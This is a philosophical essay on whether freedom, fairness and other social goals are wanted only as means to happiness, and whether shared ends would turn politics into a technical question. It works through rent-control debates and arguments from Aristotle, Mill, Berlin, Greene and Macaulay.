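# Do All Social Goals Come Down to Happiness, and Would Politics Then Be Only a Question of Method?

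## The two claims and the words they rest on

People who argue about how to run a society name many goals for it, including freedom, equality, security, economic growth, and the preservation of tradition. An old view in ethics and political philosophy holds that people want these things only because they expect them to make lives happier. Some who accept this view conclude that politics is basically a search for effective methods, much like medicine or engineering.

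The current dispute over rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge, shows why the idea is attractive. In November 2026, voters in California, New Jersey, Maine and Minnesota decided on rent control measures, and most of them passed, according to Reason's *Rent control ballot initiatives won almost everywhere* (2026). That June, the board that sets increases for New York City's rent-stabilized apartments voted seven to one for a freeze. *It's official* (Burke, 2026) notes that the board had never before approved a freeze on two-year leases.

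In disputes over rent control, opponents talk of freedom and supporters talk of fairness. *Milei Tries to Tackle Rent Control in Argentina*, an article in the free-market Mises Wire, describes the West as "once a bastion of ideas of freedom and free markets" but now a shelter for central planners. The *Argument in Favor of Proposition 33*, published by the California Secretary of State, promised that the 2024 ballot measure to expand rent control would "return fairness to the equation".

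Both sides also talk about how people's lives go. The Mises Wire article describes the planners' failures as misfortunes for ordinary people. The Californian campaigners argued that the housing crisis harms the quality of life even of people who do not rent. *Should the government set price controls on housing?*, published in a trade magazine in 2025, presents the landlords' and the tenants' cases in New York. Cea Weaver, a tenant organiser, complained that for the property industry a place for New Yorkers "to live well" comes a distant second to profit. Kenny Burgos, who heads an association of owners and managers, defended the landlords' position by appealing to tenants' interests. He argued that the city should aim for more empty apartments because these give tenants more choices and more bargaining power.

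Much of this dispute is clearly about effects. In *The hidden cost of rental regulation*, French (2026), a manager of rental properties, grants that tenants need protection but argues that many of the rules hurt the renters they were meant to help. The main example is Seattle's coming ban on extra rental fees, which forbids a monthly charge for pets but still allows a pet deposit of up to 25 percent of rent. French expects owners who cannot recover the cost of pets to stop accepting them, which would leave tenants with pets fewer homes to choose from. Someone could dispute that forecast and still fully share French's aim of protecting tenants.

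Other parts are harder to interpret. Opponents of the California measure objected that it would let officials tell homeowners what to charge for a single room. That could be a prediction that officials will set rents badly and leave people worse off, or a belief that owners should set their own rents whatever the effect on anyone's happiness.

The argument that politics is only a question of method contains two claims. The *reduction claim* is that people want their stated social goals only as means to happiness. The *collapse claim* is that if everyone shares one final aim, political questions become questions of method. The reduction claim is about what people want, while the collapse claim is conditional and doesn't require the shared aim to be happiness. It would apply equally to a community whose members wanted only the glory of God.

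Either claim could be true without the other. If every landlord, tenant and legislator wanted only the happiness of the whole city, they might still disagree about how far a gain for sitting tenants makes up for a loss to people still looking for an apartment. If that disagreement is not about method, the collapse claim fails although the reduction claim holds. Now suppose that full agreement on final aims would leave politics to the experts, but that people never reach that agreement because some of them want freedom even where it makes nobody happier. Then the collapse claim holds and the reduction claim fails.

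The reduction claim alone does not make politics a question of method, because it could be true of people who each want only their own happiness, or their own family's. These people would no more share an aim than two people who each want the last apartment on the market. For politics to be only a question of method, everybody must also want the same people's happiness.

### Final aims and means

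A *final aim*, or end, is something a person wants for its own sake. A *means* is something a person wants because it leads to something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a sister who has pneumonia. Her sibling wants to give her penicillin, but only because they expect it to cure her. If they came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Their wish to give her the drug depends on what they believe it does, even though they want her to live in either case.

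The same essay puts the distinction into the notation of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Each outcome O gets a number U(O), its utility, for how much the person wants it: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. Each action A has some probability of leading to each outcome, written P(O | A). With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of utility times probability:

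EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3. U contains all of the person's final aims and has no entry for penicillin. Penicillin's value comes entirely from P, which contains only beliefs about what causes what.

In these terms, the reduction claim is that everyone's U depends on happiness alone. The collapse claim is that people with the same final aim can differ over policy only where their P differs, and P is a matter of fact. When one person chooses for one patient, finding the best option from U and P is arithmetic. A government chooses for many people at once, and most policies make some of them happier and others less happy, so it also needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns many people's happiness into one ranking of policies. One such rule adds up everyone's happiness, and another ranks policies by how the least happy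 person fares. The collapse claim depends a great deal on whether choosing between such rules is itself a question of method.

A thing can be both a means and a final aim. Health is the usual example. People want it because it lets them work, travel and look after their children, but many also want it for itself and would count its loss as a loss even if they could get everything it made possible some other way. So showing that health is a means does not show that people want it *only* as a means, which the reduction claim requires. Likewise, if free people turned out to be happier everywhere, that would show that freedom is a good means to happiness, but not whether people also want it for its own sake.

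The LessWrong essay makes a similar point about guns. Two people can agree that crime is bad but disagree about causes, one saying that a gun ban will lower crime and the other that it will raise it. But the opponent of the ban may also care about freedom, either as a final aim or as one more means. According to the essay, people probably can't tell which it is by looking inward, since "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief.

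### Two senses of happiness, and what surveys measure

In the *broad sense*, happiness is whatever makes a life go well for the person living it. Weaver's phrase about living well refers to happiness in this sense, which leaves open whether a good life consists of pleasure, achievement, close family ties or something else. In the *narrow sense*, happiness is a specific, measurable state of mind, such as pleasant feeling or satisfaction with life. The reduction claim means something different in each sense, and a critic may suspect its defenders of switching between the two.

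Researchers who measure happiness usually speak of *subjective well-being*, which is what surveys capture when they ask people how happy or how satisfied with life they are. The standard reference is a set of guidelines from the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries. It divides subjective well-being into three parts. The first is affect, a person's emotional states, usually at or around a particular time. Questions about feelings over a short period, such as the past 24 hours, give the most accurate answers. The second is life evaluation, a considered judgement of one's life as a whole or of some aspect of it. Life satisfaction is the familiar version. The third is eudaimonia, a sense of meaning, which covers whether people find what they do worthwhile and whether they feel competent, autonomous and able to grow.

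Life satisfaction, feelings and a sense of meaning do not always go together. A parent of a newborn may report tired, irritable days and a deep sense of purpose in the same interview. The OECD considers each of the three valuable in itself and advises statisticians to measure all of them where they can. In practice, life satisfaction dominates. By 2023, close to 90 percent of OECD countries were asking about it in nationally representative household surveys, but they still differed in how they measured feelings and meaning. Findings about "happiness" are therefore very often about life satisfaction.

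The guidelines also distinguish subjective well-being from well-being in general, which for the OECD includes income, health, knowledge and skills, safety, the environment and social connections as well. That longer list is only one way to spell out happiness in the broad sense, and a person could reject half the items and still want people's lives to go well.

### Berlin's conditional

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known statement of the collapse claim, though he thought its condition would never be met. His 1958 inaugural lecture as Oxford's professor of social and political theory, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, printed as Berlin (1969), begins with the thought that political theory depends on disagreement. "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means," Berlin argued, and such questions are technical, not political, so experts or machines could settle them as engineers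 and doctors settle theirs. He anticipated the reply that even a society of saintly anarchists, with no conflict over ultimate purposes, would have constitutional and legislative problems to solve, and dismissed it as a mistake.

The word "where" makes Berlin's claim conditional. He said what would follow if people agreed on ends, but did not claim that they do. In the last part of the lecture he denied outright that they do, saying that "the ends of men are many" and that not all of them are compatible, even in principle. There he listed happiness with equality, justice, security and public order as values against which a society has to weigh liberty. Earlier he had insisted that liberty is liberty, and not equality, fairness or human happiness. On this account, someone who gives up freedom to relieve other people's misery may be right to do so but has still lost some freedom, and calling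 the result a different kind of freedom only confuses matters. Berlin added that to suppose all values sit on one scale is to treat moral decision as something a slide rule could perform. So he accepted the collapse claim but rejected the reduction claim, and the two positions are consistent.

Berlin was arguing against people who believed that agreement on ends would come. They expected some great transformation, such as the final triumph of reason or the proletarian revolution, to turn political and moral problems into technological ones. Berlin took this to be the meaning of a phrase credited to the early French socialist Henri de Saint-Simon, "replacing the government of persons by the administration of things", and of the Marxist prophecy that the state would wither away.

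The phrase has a more complicated history than Berlin knew. The historian Ben Kafka, in *The Administration of Things*, traces it to Auguste Comte, then Saint-Simon's junior collaborator, who wrote in a text of 1822 that the government of things replaces that of men. Comte meant that scientists would discover the laws of social development, and that these laws would replace the arbitrary will of rulers. Friedrich Engels reworked the idea in 1878. He thought the state existed to hold down an exploited class, so once classes had gone it would have nothing left to repress and would die out, while the running of production would remain. Engels did not reserve that work for experts, and Kafka reads his version as, if anything, an attack on expertise. Later critics thought the hope dangerous. The French sociologist Raymond Aron, whom Kafka quotes, concluded from the totalitarian regimes of the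 twentieth century that whoever wants to administer all objects must control all individuals too.

Comte expected science to end political conflict, and Engels expected revolution to. The argument from happiness does not depend on either. If the reduction claim is true, people already agree on their final aim but don't notice because they call it by different names.

### What would count as evidence

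The reduction claim is about people's reasons for wanting things, so the most direct test is to separate a goal from its effect on happiness and see whether anyone still wants it. Philosophers do this by asking someone why they want freedom, then why they want whatever they named in reply, and noting where the answers stop. Experimenters describe two situations, one happier and the other freer or fairer, and ask people which they would choose. The choice a person says they would make is called a *stated preference*. If people regularly choose the option they expect to be less happy, that is evidence against the reduction claim, at least for happiness in the narrow sense. If they stop wanting freedom once it no longer adds to happiness, that supports the claim. However, people may choose differently when the choice is real. Large surveys of what people value test the claim less directly, by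 showing whether the many values people name reduce to a few, and whether happiness is what remains.

The collapse claim is about what would follow if everyone wanted the same thing, so a survey of what people do want is irrelevant to it. The first, formal test is to assume that everyone has the same final aim and the same beliefs about the effects of every policy, and then look for a political choice on which they could still disagree. One such choice is enough to refute the strict form of the claim, provided that it is not itself a question of method.

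Observation can provide evidence for or against a looser version of the claim, that most real political disagreement is about facts. If that is true, people who come to accept the same facts about a policy should move closer together on the policy itself. French and Weaver could test this if they ever agreed on how many Seattle landlords would turn away tenants with pets and how much the ban would save everyone else. Governments that have adopted happiness as an official aim also provide evidence, since their officials and legislators have had to find out what they still disagreed about.

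## The argument from asking why people want what they want

People asked why they go to work will probably say that they need the money, and if asked why they need it, they will mention the rent. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who trained as a philosopher, ran through this exchange in a 2021 interview with Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages effective donations. His imaginary worker pays rent to avoid living outside, where it is cold, and dislikes the cold because it is painful. When Greene asks what is wrong with pain, the worker can only answer that it is just bad.

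Philosophers have used such exchanges for more than two thousand years to argue that happiness lies behind everything else people want. Applied to social goals, the argument has four steps:

1. Whenever a person wants some social goal, it makes sense to ask why, and the person can usually name something further that the goal leads to.
2. The reasons cannot go on for ever, so every chain of reasons ends in something the person wants for its own sake.
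3. Every chain ends in happiness.
4. Therefore people want every social goal only as a means to happiness.

The conclusion is the reduction claim. A shared political aim would take one more step, from each person's happiness to everybody's.

### The argument from Aristotle to Layard

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle used crafts to show how one goal serves another. Bridle-making serves riding, and military riding serves the general's strategy. He argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain". He put politics at the top because it decides which sciences a city should study and makes use of strategy, economics and rhetoric. He concluded that the goal of politics must include the goals of all the others.

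A few pages later Aristotle explains why happiness is that end. People choose wealth and flutes for the sake of other things, but they choose happiness only for itself. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues for the sake of happiness, but would still choose them "if nothing resulted from them". So although Aristotle thinks every chain of reasons ends in happiness, he denies that people want everything else only as a means.

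Aristotle also meant happiness in the broad sense. He observed that nearly everyone agrees on the word and takes it to mean living well, but that people disagree about what happiness is. The same man may say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. Aristotle conceded that calling happiness the chief good sounds like a platitude until somebody says what it consists in. His own answer was a complete life of activity in accordance with virtue, which is very different from a pleasant mood.

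Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), comes closer to Greene's version. He imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, and he cannot say why he hates pain. Or he wants to stay healthy so that he can work and earn money, which he wants because it brings pleasure. Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He wanted to show that reason alone cannot supply people's ultimate ends. People can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but they would want nothing at all unless something appealed to them directly. He also called virtue an end that is desirable on its own account, but said people want it for the immediate satisfaction it gives. Whether he recognised one kind of final aim or two depends on whether that satisfaction is what people ultimately want.

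The British economist Richard Layard, whose 2005 book *Happiness* did much to revive the idea, gave two grounds for making happiness the goal. *Analysing the route to happiness*, a column in the Financial Express, quotes both: happiness is "our overall motivational device", and it is "self-evidently good" as no other good is. The first is a claim about how people's minds work, and the second is about what is worth having. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *The Case for Wellbeing*, rely on the second. People can say what makes health, income, freedom, respect or peace good, and most of their answers come back to how people feel. Nobody can give a reason why it matters how people feel, and Layard and De Neve think none is needed. They mean happiness in the narrow sense, which they measure mainly by asking about life satisfaction.

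Layard and De Neve add an argument from the needs of policymakers. Policy A may do better than policy B on one goal and worse on another, so a government with several goals needs weights, and they think only a single objective can supply them. But a government needs only a consistent ranking of outcomes to choose coherently, and the utility U that expresses the ranking can depend on health, freedom and happiness together. A couple choosing between a larger home and a shorter commute may likewise weigh one against the other. Layard and De Neve could reply that the couple are really asking which home will make them happier. Perhaps they are, but this reply repeats the claim that all goals reduce to happiness, so it cannot support that claim.

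### Public debt and a clean environment

The chain of questions also works on public goals. In the *New Yorker*, the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert reviewed several books on happiness research and policy, including one in which Derek Bok concluded that growing inequality should not worry people much, since it does not make those at the bottom less happy. Kolbert objected that wrecking the planet would be wrong even if people enjoyed doing it, and that the same goes for leaving debts to later generations and shrugging off inequality. *Happiness is not the only thing*, a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, points out that someone who values only happiness can easily reply that a ruined climate and a large debt are bad because they would make future people less happy.

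The writer then in effect proposes a test. Suppose people value some material good because they expect it to make them happier, and psychologists discover that it does not. Those people have made a mistake, and it would make no sense for them to insist that the good must be valuable in some other way.

The argument depends on whether the supposition is true. Take two people who want lower public debt. One fears that interest payments will leave less money for hospitals. If she learned that her grandchildren would be just as happy with the debt as without it, she would have no reason left to object. The other thinks it unfair to spend money that people who had no say will have to repay, and he would still object after hearing the same news. Both want lower debt, but only the first wants it as a means to happiness. The post does not take the hedonist view that only pleasure matters in the end.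 It would at least allow that some things count apart from how they feel, and it names achievement, knowledge, beauty and relationships.

### Where the chains end

Aristotle's argument that the reasons for wanting things must come to an end has a gap, because a chain of reasons can loop back on itself instead of going on for ever. In *Aristotle on the Best Good*, Vranas (2005) describes a person who pursues *a* because of *b*, *b* because of *c*, and *c* because of *a*. Someone who works to afford a car and needs the car to get to work is in a small circle like this. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, whom Vranas quotes, object that a person who wanted nothing in the circle for its own sake could get all of it and still have nothing they really wanted. Vranas answers that the person may also want some things in the circle for their own sake. This still leaves people with final aims, which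 is all the reduction claim needs at this point, but it undermines Aristotle's stronger conclusion that there must be something people never want as a means.

The claim that all the chains end in happiness is much harder to defend. Grant that every chain ends somewhere. It doesn't follow that they all end in the same place, any more than it follows, in an example from Reeve, a translator of Aristotle, that if each boy loves a girl then there is one girl whom all the boys love. In logical notation, the two statements differ only in the order of "every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

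∀c ∃e (chain c ends at e)

∃e ∀c (chain c ends at e)

The second implies the first, but the first does not imply the second.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused Aristotle of sliding from the claim that every chain of wants must end somewhere to the claim that all chains end in the same place. Scholars still argue about whether he did. Vranas counts J. L. Ackrill and Peter Geach among those who made the same charge. Others, including Terence Irwin and Richard Kraut, reply that Aristotle may only have been saying what would follow if there were one end for everything. He also writes that if action has more than one end, the good we can achieve will be all of them.

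Vranas proves a small theorem on his behalf. An end is universal if people pursue everything for its sake, and non-instrumental if they pursue it for the sake of nothing else. If there is at least one end of each kind, then there is exactly one non-instrumental end, and it is also the only universal one. Suppose *a* is universal. Then people pursue everything else for the sake of *a*, so only *a* can be non-instrumental. Since at least one end is non-instrumental, it must be *a*. If *b* were also universal, people would pursue *a* for the sake of *b*, and *a* would not be non-instrumental. The proof is valid, but it assumes that a universal end exists, which is what a defender of the reduction claim has to establish.

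*The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) offers another defence of Aristotle. It reads him as recommending that rational people organise their lives around one final end. On this reading, an endless chain of desires is possible but a poor use of reason. The recommendation may be good advice, but it is not evidence that people already live that way.

So the only way to find out where the chains end is to follow them. Greene starts from work, which many people do mainly for the money, but we could start instead with a widow who wants to know whether her husband was faithful. She may expect the truth to make her miserable and still want it. If someone asks why, she may have nothing to add except that she wants to know, so her chain ends at truth. A man who wants a court to overturn a stranger's conviction may say that the stranger didn't do it and be baffled by the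 next "why", so his chain ends at justice.

In a 2013 talk at the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, Greene said that dishonesty matters because it hurts people. They lose money, for instance, and then cannot get what they need to support themselves. That reason covers most lies, but many people also object to lies that nobody discovers and nobody suffers from.

The questioning may also push people towards happiness as an answer. "Why does that matter?" sounds like a request for a consequence, and someone who has just said "because it's fair" may come up with one out of politeness. Researchers who ask people such strings of questions, in what they call laddering interviews, face the same difficulty. Aristotle's phrase suggests a better question, "Would you still choose it if nothing resulted from it?"

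### Wanting a thing and being pleased to get it

A defender can reply that the widow would be more at peace once she knew, and that the man would be glad to see the stranger freed. People usually are pleased when they get what they want. The English clergyman Joseph Butler answered this argument in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). His opponents held that people who act from love, ambition or pity are only after their own pleasure. Butler replied that the things these people pursue would give them no pleasure unless they already wanted them. News of the prisoner's release pleases the man only if he cared about the prisoner. The pleasure depends on the desire, so it cannot be what the desire was for.

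This works better for some desires than for others. Someone who orders a second dessert may well want only the pleasure. But the reduction claim is about all social goals, so Butler needs only some exceptions to refute it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point in his essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Suppose he gets a headache while writing a blog post and takes an ibuprofen. He wants less pain, but that may not be his most important reason for taking the pill. Yudkowsky argues that to reduce all value to happiness, one must show that happiness is the only result that counts, not just that it matters in most decisions or even that it is the most important result of every decision. He credits the point to Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson.

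The essay opens with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky told him that he would make sure never to take them. He wants the discovery to be real as well as enjoyable. He also wants people to reach their future by their own efforts, and he would mind someone secretly steering them, even if they never found out.

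Yudkowsky concedes that he can't think of any lifeless object he would value for itself if nobody ever experienced it, such as a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room. This may give Greene and Layard some support, because everything he cares about seems to involve experience. But a painting could need a viewer to have any value and still be worth more than the viewer's pleasure. Yudkowsky can speak only for himself, and it would take experiments to find out how many people would refuse the pill.

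### Mill's parts of happiness

The nineteenth-century British philosopher John Stuart Mill had a subtler defence. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued for the doctrine of that name, which judges conduct by how much happiness it produces and counts everyone's happiness equally. He admitted that people want things that ordinary language distinguishes from happiness, such as virtue, and that some people want virtue for itself. He answered that such things can become *parts* of happiness.

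Mill's clearest example is money. He says it is no more desirable in itself than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people first want it for what it will buy. They come to associate it with everything it gets them, until some want to possess it more than they want to spend it. Money has then changed from a means to happiness into a part of it, and these people are happy to have it and unhappy without it. Mill thought the same happens with power, fame and virtue, although the love of virtue makes people a blessing to their neighbours and the love of money often makes them harmful. On this view happiness is a whole that contains music, health and virtue, rather than a separate feeling they produce.

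Mill's account is plausible if happiness is understood broadly. A woman who has wanted for years to run her own shop need not see the shop as a means to contentment, and she may sensibly say that running it is part of what a happy life means for her. But his account gives up the reduction claim as a claim about means. He writes that people who love virtue for itself desire it "not as a means to happiness, but as a part of their happiness". If virtue can become a part, so can freedom, equality or tradition. Then a politician who wants freedom for its own sake and another who wants equality for its own sake both want "happiness", but only because each counts a favourite goal as part of it. Using the same word for both goals does not turn any of their disagreement into a question of method.

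Elsewhere in the chapter Mill makes a more definite claim, that people who want virtue for its own sake want it because having it is a pleasure, or because lacking it is a pain, or both. This is happiness in the narrow sense, so Butler's objection applies, since a person who did not care about virtue would get no pleasure from having it. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the most famous attack on Mill, also ridiculed Mill's treatment of money. He argued that if happiness is pleasure and money is part of happiness, then the actual coins must be part of the miser's pleasant feelings.

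Mill said that whether people want anything except pleasure is a question of fact, to be settled by carefully observing ourselves and others. Yet he also said that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, which would leave nothing for observation to settle. He discussed one apparent exception, the person of firm principle who carries on when the pains outweigh the pleasures, and explained it as habit. The will, he wrote, begins as "the child of desire" and later continues without it.

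Habit cannot explain why a clerk would, for the first time in her life, report a dishonest employer when she expects to suffer for it. Mill could say that the thought of keeping quiet pained her more than the thought of speaking up, but he could have said the reverse if she had kept quiet. Because his explanation would fit either choice, it doesn't help us work out what she wanted.

One reader who commented under Yudkowsky's essay cheerfully accepts this. The reader suggests that if there are no reasons beyond the final reason, then the final reason must be happiness, and the word works as "a convention like saying QED at the end of a proof". Anyone can adopt this convention, but it won't help a legislature choose between two budgets.

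Unlike Mill, Layard and De Neve keep virtue out of well-being. They think that including it would "confuse means with ends". In their view, people should be virtuous because it makes others, and often themselves, feel better. They also doubt that self-reports can measure virtue, since the Nazis thought that what they were doing was worthwhile. Excluding virtue keeps the claim that all social goals come down to happiness definite enough that it could be false, but it also leaves them without Mill's way of explaining why some people want virtue, or money, for its own sake.

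### From "desired" to "desirable"

Even if people wanted only happiness, it would not obviously follow that society should aim at it. Mill tried to connect the two in the most criticised passage of his book. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he argued, the "sole evidence" that something is desirable is that people desire it.

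Moore objected that "desirable" means worth desiring, whereas "visible" means able to be seen. People desire revenge and a tenth drink, which shows only that these things can be desired. Moore's better-known open question argument, about the meaning of "good", builds on the same distinction between what people desire and what is worth desiring.

Mill's defenders answer that he was offering evidence, not a deduction. He begins the chapter by saying that questions about ultimate ends cannot be settled by proof in the ordinary sense. In the book's opening chapter, he had spoken of a "larger meaning of the word proof", which covers any considerations that can lead a thinking person to accept or reject a doctrine. On this reading, people's desires are evidence of what is desirable much as their eyesight is evidence of what is in front of them. Either can mislead, and people can correct both by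 looking again, but they have nothing else to start from. Hume held a similar view, that ultimate ends appeal to people's feelings and not to their intellect.

The defence fits Mill's wording and clears him of resting the case on a pun, but it makes his task harder. If desiring something is evidence that it is desirable, then some people's desire for freedom or fairness for its own sake is evidence that these are desirable too. Mill saw this and wrote that "by the same rule" he had to show that people never desire anything except happiness. His only way of showing that is to treat everything else they desire as a part of happiness, so his proof can be no stronger than that doctrine.

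### From one's own happiness to everyone's

The remaining question is whose happiness people want. Mill says that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is "therefore, a good to the aggregate of all persons". But an aggregate does not want anything, and its members may want conflicting things, like the two people who each want the last apartment.

In a letter of 1868, Mill explained that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of them must be a good. He did not mean that every person's happiness is a good to every other person. This is a claim about what is good, and it assumes that the happiness of different people adds up. It gives A no reason to care about B, because asking why A wants things led only to A's own happiness.

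Layard takes the step more openly. In an article for Prospect, he first makes a claim about everybody, that the desire to be happy is central to human nature. He then says that he himself, following the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, wants a society in which each person's happiness counts equally.

Greene also separates the two questions, asking first who matters and then what matters. He uses the chain of whys only for the second. For the first he relies on the golden rule and on a practical need, which he explains with a story about herders. Several tribes have each worked out their own rules for sharing land, some individualist and some communal, and they pray to different gods. Then a fire clears the forest between them and they all move onto the same new pasture. Each tribe's morality allows its own members to live together, but the tribes now need a "metamorality" that settles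 conflicts between moralities without favouring any tribe. Happiness can be their common currency. In *Morality Scaled Up with Joshua Greene*, a podcast from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Greene applied the collapse claim by advising people whose moral instincts conflict to ask which option, on the evidence, is more likely to lead to a happier outcome overall.

Greene does not claim that people are already impartial. On his evolutionary account, moral feelings developed because they helped groups hold together and outcompete other groups. At the Carnegie Council he described an experiment in which people imagined being on holiday in a poor country when a typhoon struck. As Greene recalled, 68 percent said they were obliged to help by donating. Other participants imagined being at home while a friend there showed them everything by smartphone, and only about half as many felt obliged.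 Greene thinks this difference makes no moral sense and hopes people will reason their way past it, much as they overcame natural selection's pressure toward large families by inventing birth control. So for Greene, people should come to want everyone's happiness equally, but a chain of questions about their own rent will not show that they already do.

In *Mechanical Morals*, a review of Greene's book in First Things, Peter Wicks accuses Greene of conflating two kinds of rationality. Adding up costs and benefits may be a rational way to pursue happiness, but this does not show that it is rational to adopt happiness as the goal. Wicks also argues that people cannot accept a moral principle just because doing so would spare them a quarrel, since they need some reason to think it is true. He doubts that the quarrel would end, and Greene himself stresses how readily people bend evidence to fit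 what they already believe. A reviewer in the New Statesman points out that the tribes would have to override, among other things, ordinary beliefs about individual rights and about special obligations to particular people.

Greene answers some of this. He admits that it is "highly controversial" to say that everything comes down to experience, and that most philosophers reject the theory because of examples in which it seems to recommend something terrible. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Greene replies that the horror people feel at this depends on details of no moral importance. In one study, about 30 percent of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, while about 60 percent of those who considered a different version approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. He also points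 to Bentham, who around 1785 asked what harm homosexuality did, found none, and wrote a defence of it when the law still punished it with death. To the objection about bent evidence, Greene replies that a question about what makes people happy at least has a true answer, whereas he regards talk of rights as a cover for gut reactions.

The trolley results give some reason to distrust particular intuitions, but they don't single out happiness as the right aim. The last answer in Greene's own chain, that pain is just bad, is also a gut reaction with an evolutionary history. His comparison with currency also proves less than he needs, because everyone accepts money but hardly anyone wants only money. A devout tribe could agree that happiness matters and still hold that worship matters more, and their agreement would not settle how much happiness makes up for neglecting a god. In *Moral Tribes*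 Greene himself says only that concern for happiness and suffering lies behind "nearly everything else that we value", so disputes over the remaining values would not be disputes about method.

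## Whether "what should society aim at?" remains a question if everyone wants happiness

Suppose the chain of whys had worked, and people really did want happiness and everything else for its sake. Asking what society should aim at might then look pointless, since everyone would already know the answer. Plenty of people hold a version of this view without a philosophical argument for it. The blog The Underground Thomist describes a conversation with a woman who could not understand current political divisions because she thought most people want the same thing. She and others in the conversation suggested that biased news, social media and money in politics were hiding the agreement. The blogger replied that everyone does want to be happy, but that people have radically different ideas of what happiness is and how to get it.

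### Agreement on a word

As Aristotle observed, people who all say they want happiness may not want the same thing. How much this matters depends on whether they disagree about means or ends. When a poor man says, in Aristotle's example, that happiness is wealth, he may be predicting that wealth would make him feel happy. If he gets rich, stays miserable and admits he was wrong, then he wanted wealth as a means, and his disagreement with a neighbour who recommended friendship was about method. But he may think that doing well consists in being rich. In that case, if he gets rich and stays miserable, he will still say he is doing well. He and the neighbour disagree about the end, although they both call it happiness.

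In the second chapter of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant calls happiness "such an indeterminate concept" that although everyone wishes for it, nobody can say definitely and consistently what they themselves are wishing for. Riches may bring worry and envy, knowledge may only reveal evils a person had been spared, a long life may be a long misery, and good health may allow excesses that poor health would have prevented. To be certain what would make them happy, a person would have to know everything. Kant concluded that nobody can give strict rules for becoming happy, only advice that usually helps, such as to be frugal and polite.

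The online magazine Big Think explains Kant's passage by saying that people could always be richer or more learned than they are. This is partly right, since Kant did think of happiness as a maximum of well-being, now and in the future. But most of his examples are about consequences that people fail to foresee, and modern researchers can answer this difficulty with surveys. A survey of a hundred thousand people can show whether the rich worry more than others do, even if no rich person can be sure about their own case. Governments mostly deal with averages, so they don't need to be omniscient.

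Suppose the survey shows that rich people worry more and also enjoy themselves more. Whether they are happier depends on how much enjoyment makes up for a given amount of worry, and somebody has to decide that before the researchers can report an answer. The researchers could ask the rich people themselves, but Kant would expect the same person's answer to change from year to year.

### Macaulay against James Mill

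People can also agree on something that is true but has no consequences. The British utilitarians faced this objection in 1829. James Mill, Bentham's ally and the father of John Stuart Mill, had written an *Essay on Government* that tried to derive a constitution from human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* summarises his argument. Government exists to increase the pleasures and reduce the pains that people get from one another. Everyone seeks pleasure and avoids pain, and labour is painful, so people will live off the labour of others if they can. Kings and aristocracies have the power to do this, so they will. Citizens who governed themselves directly would lose the time they needed for work. That leaves representative democracy, with short terms and frequent elections, so that representatives will soon be governed themselves and therefore have the same interests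 as everyone else.

Thomas Babington Macaulay, later famous as a historian, was a 28-year-old supporter of the Whigs, the party of moderate reform, when he attacked the essay in the *Edinburgh Review*. The attack and its two sequels appear in his *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. He thought Mill's whole method came down to "one simple trick of legerdemain", using a word first in one sense and then in another. Men always act from self-interest if this means only that they do what they choose to do. In that sense, a miser who skips dinner to add a shilling to a hundred thousand pounds acts from self-interest, and so do a spendthrift who runs into debt to give balls and a man who risks his life to save an enemy. Because the statement fits all three, nobody can use it to predict what any of them will do. Narrowing "self-interest" to leave out some of the motives people act on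 makes the statement informative but false. Macaulay said the same applies to pleasure and pain, and to happiness and misery.

To show how little the broad premise supports, Macaulay used it to prove roughly the opposite of Mill's conclusion. Rulers, he argued, avoid whatever gives them pain. The people's bad opinion gives them pain, and Mill had written elsewhere that hardly anyone can bear too much of it. Anything that hurts the people earns their bad opinion, so no ruler will hurt them. Macaulay did not believe this conclusion. His proof considers only one thing that rulers want, and he thought Mill's did the same.

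Macaulay accepted happiness as the aim of government and said that his whole article had assumed it, but he thought that agreeing on it would settle nothing. He predicted that "the greatest happiness" would become a phrase like "the constitution", which every party claimed for its own side. It would mean "cheap bread, dear bread, free trade, protecting duties" and anything else anyone wanted to defend. He compared such principles to the forms that law stationers sell with blanks for the names, because everything depends on how people fill them in.

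Macaulay and Mill, for example, both wanted the greatest happiness, yet Mill wanted all grown men to vote, while Macaulay wanted a property qualification low enough to admit every decent farmer and shopkeeper. A defender of the collapse claim can answer that they disagreed about method. Much of the dispute was about method, because they differed over whether poor voters would plunder the rich, which people can in principle find out.

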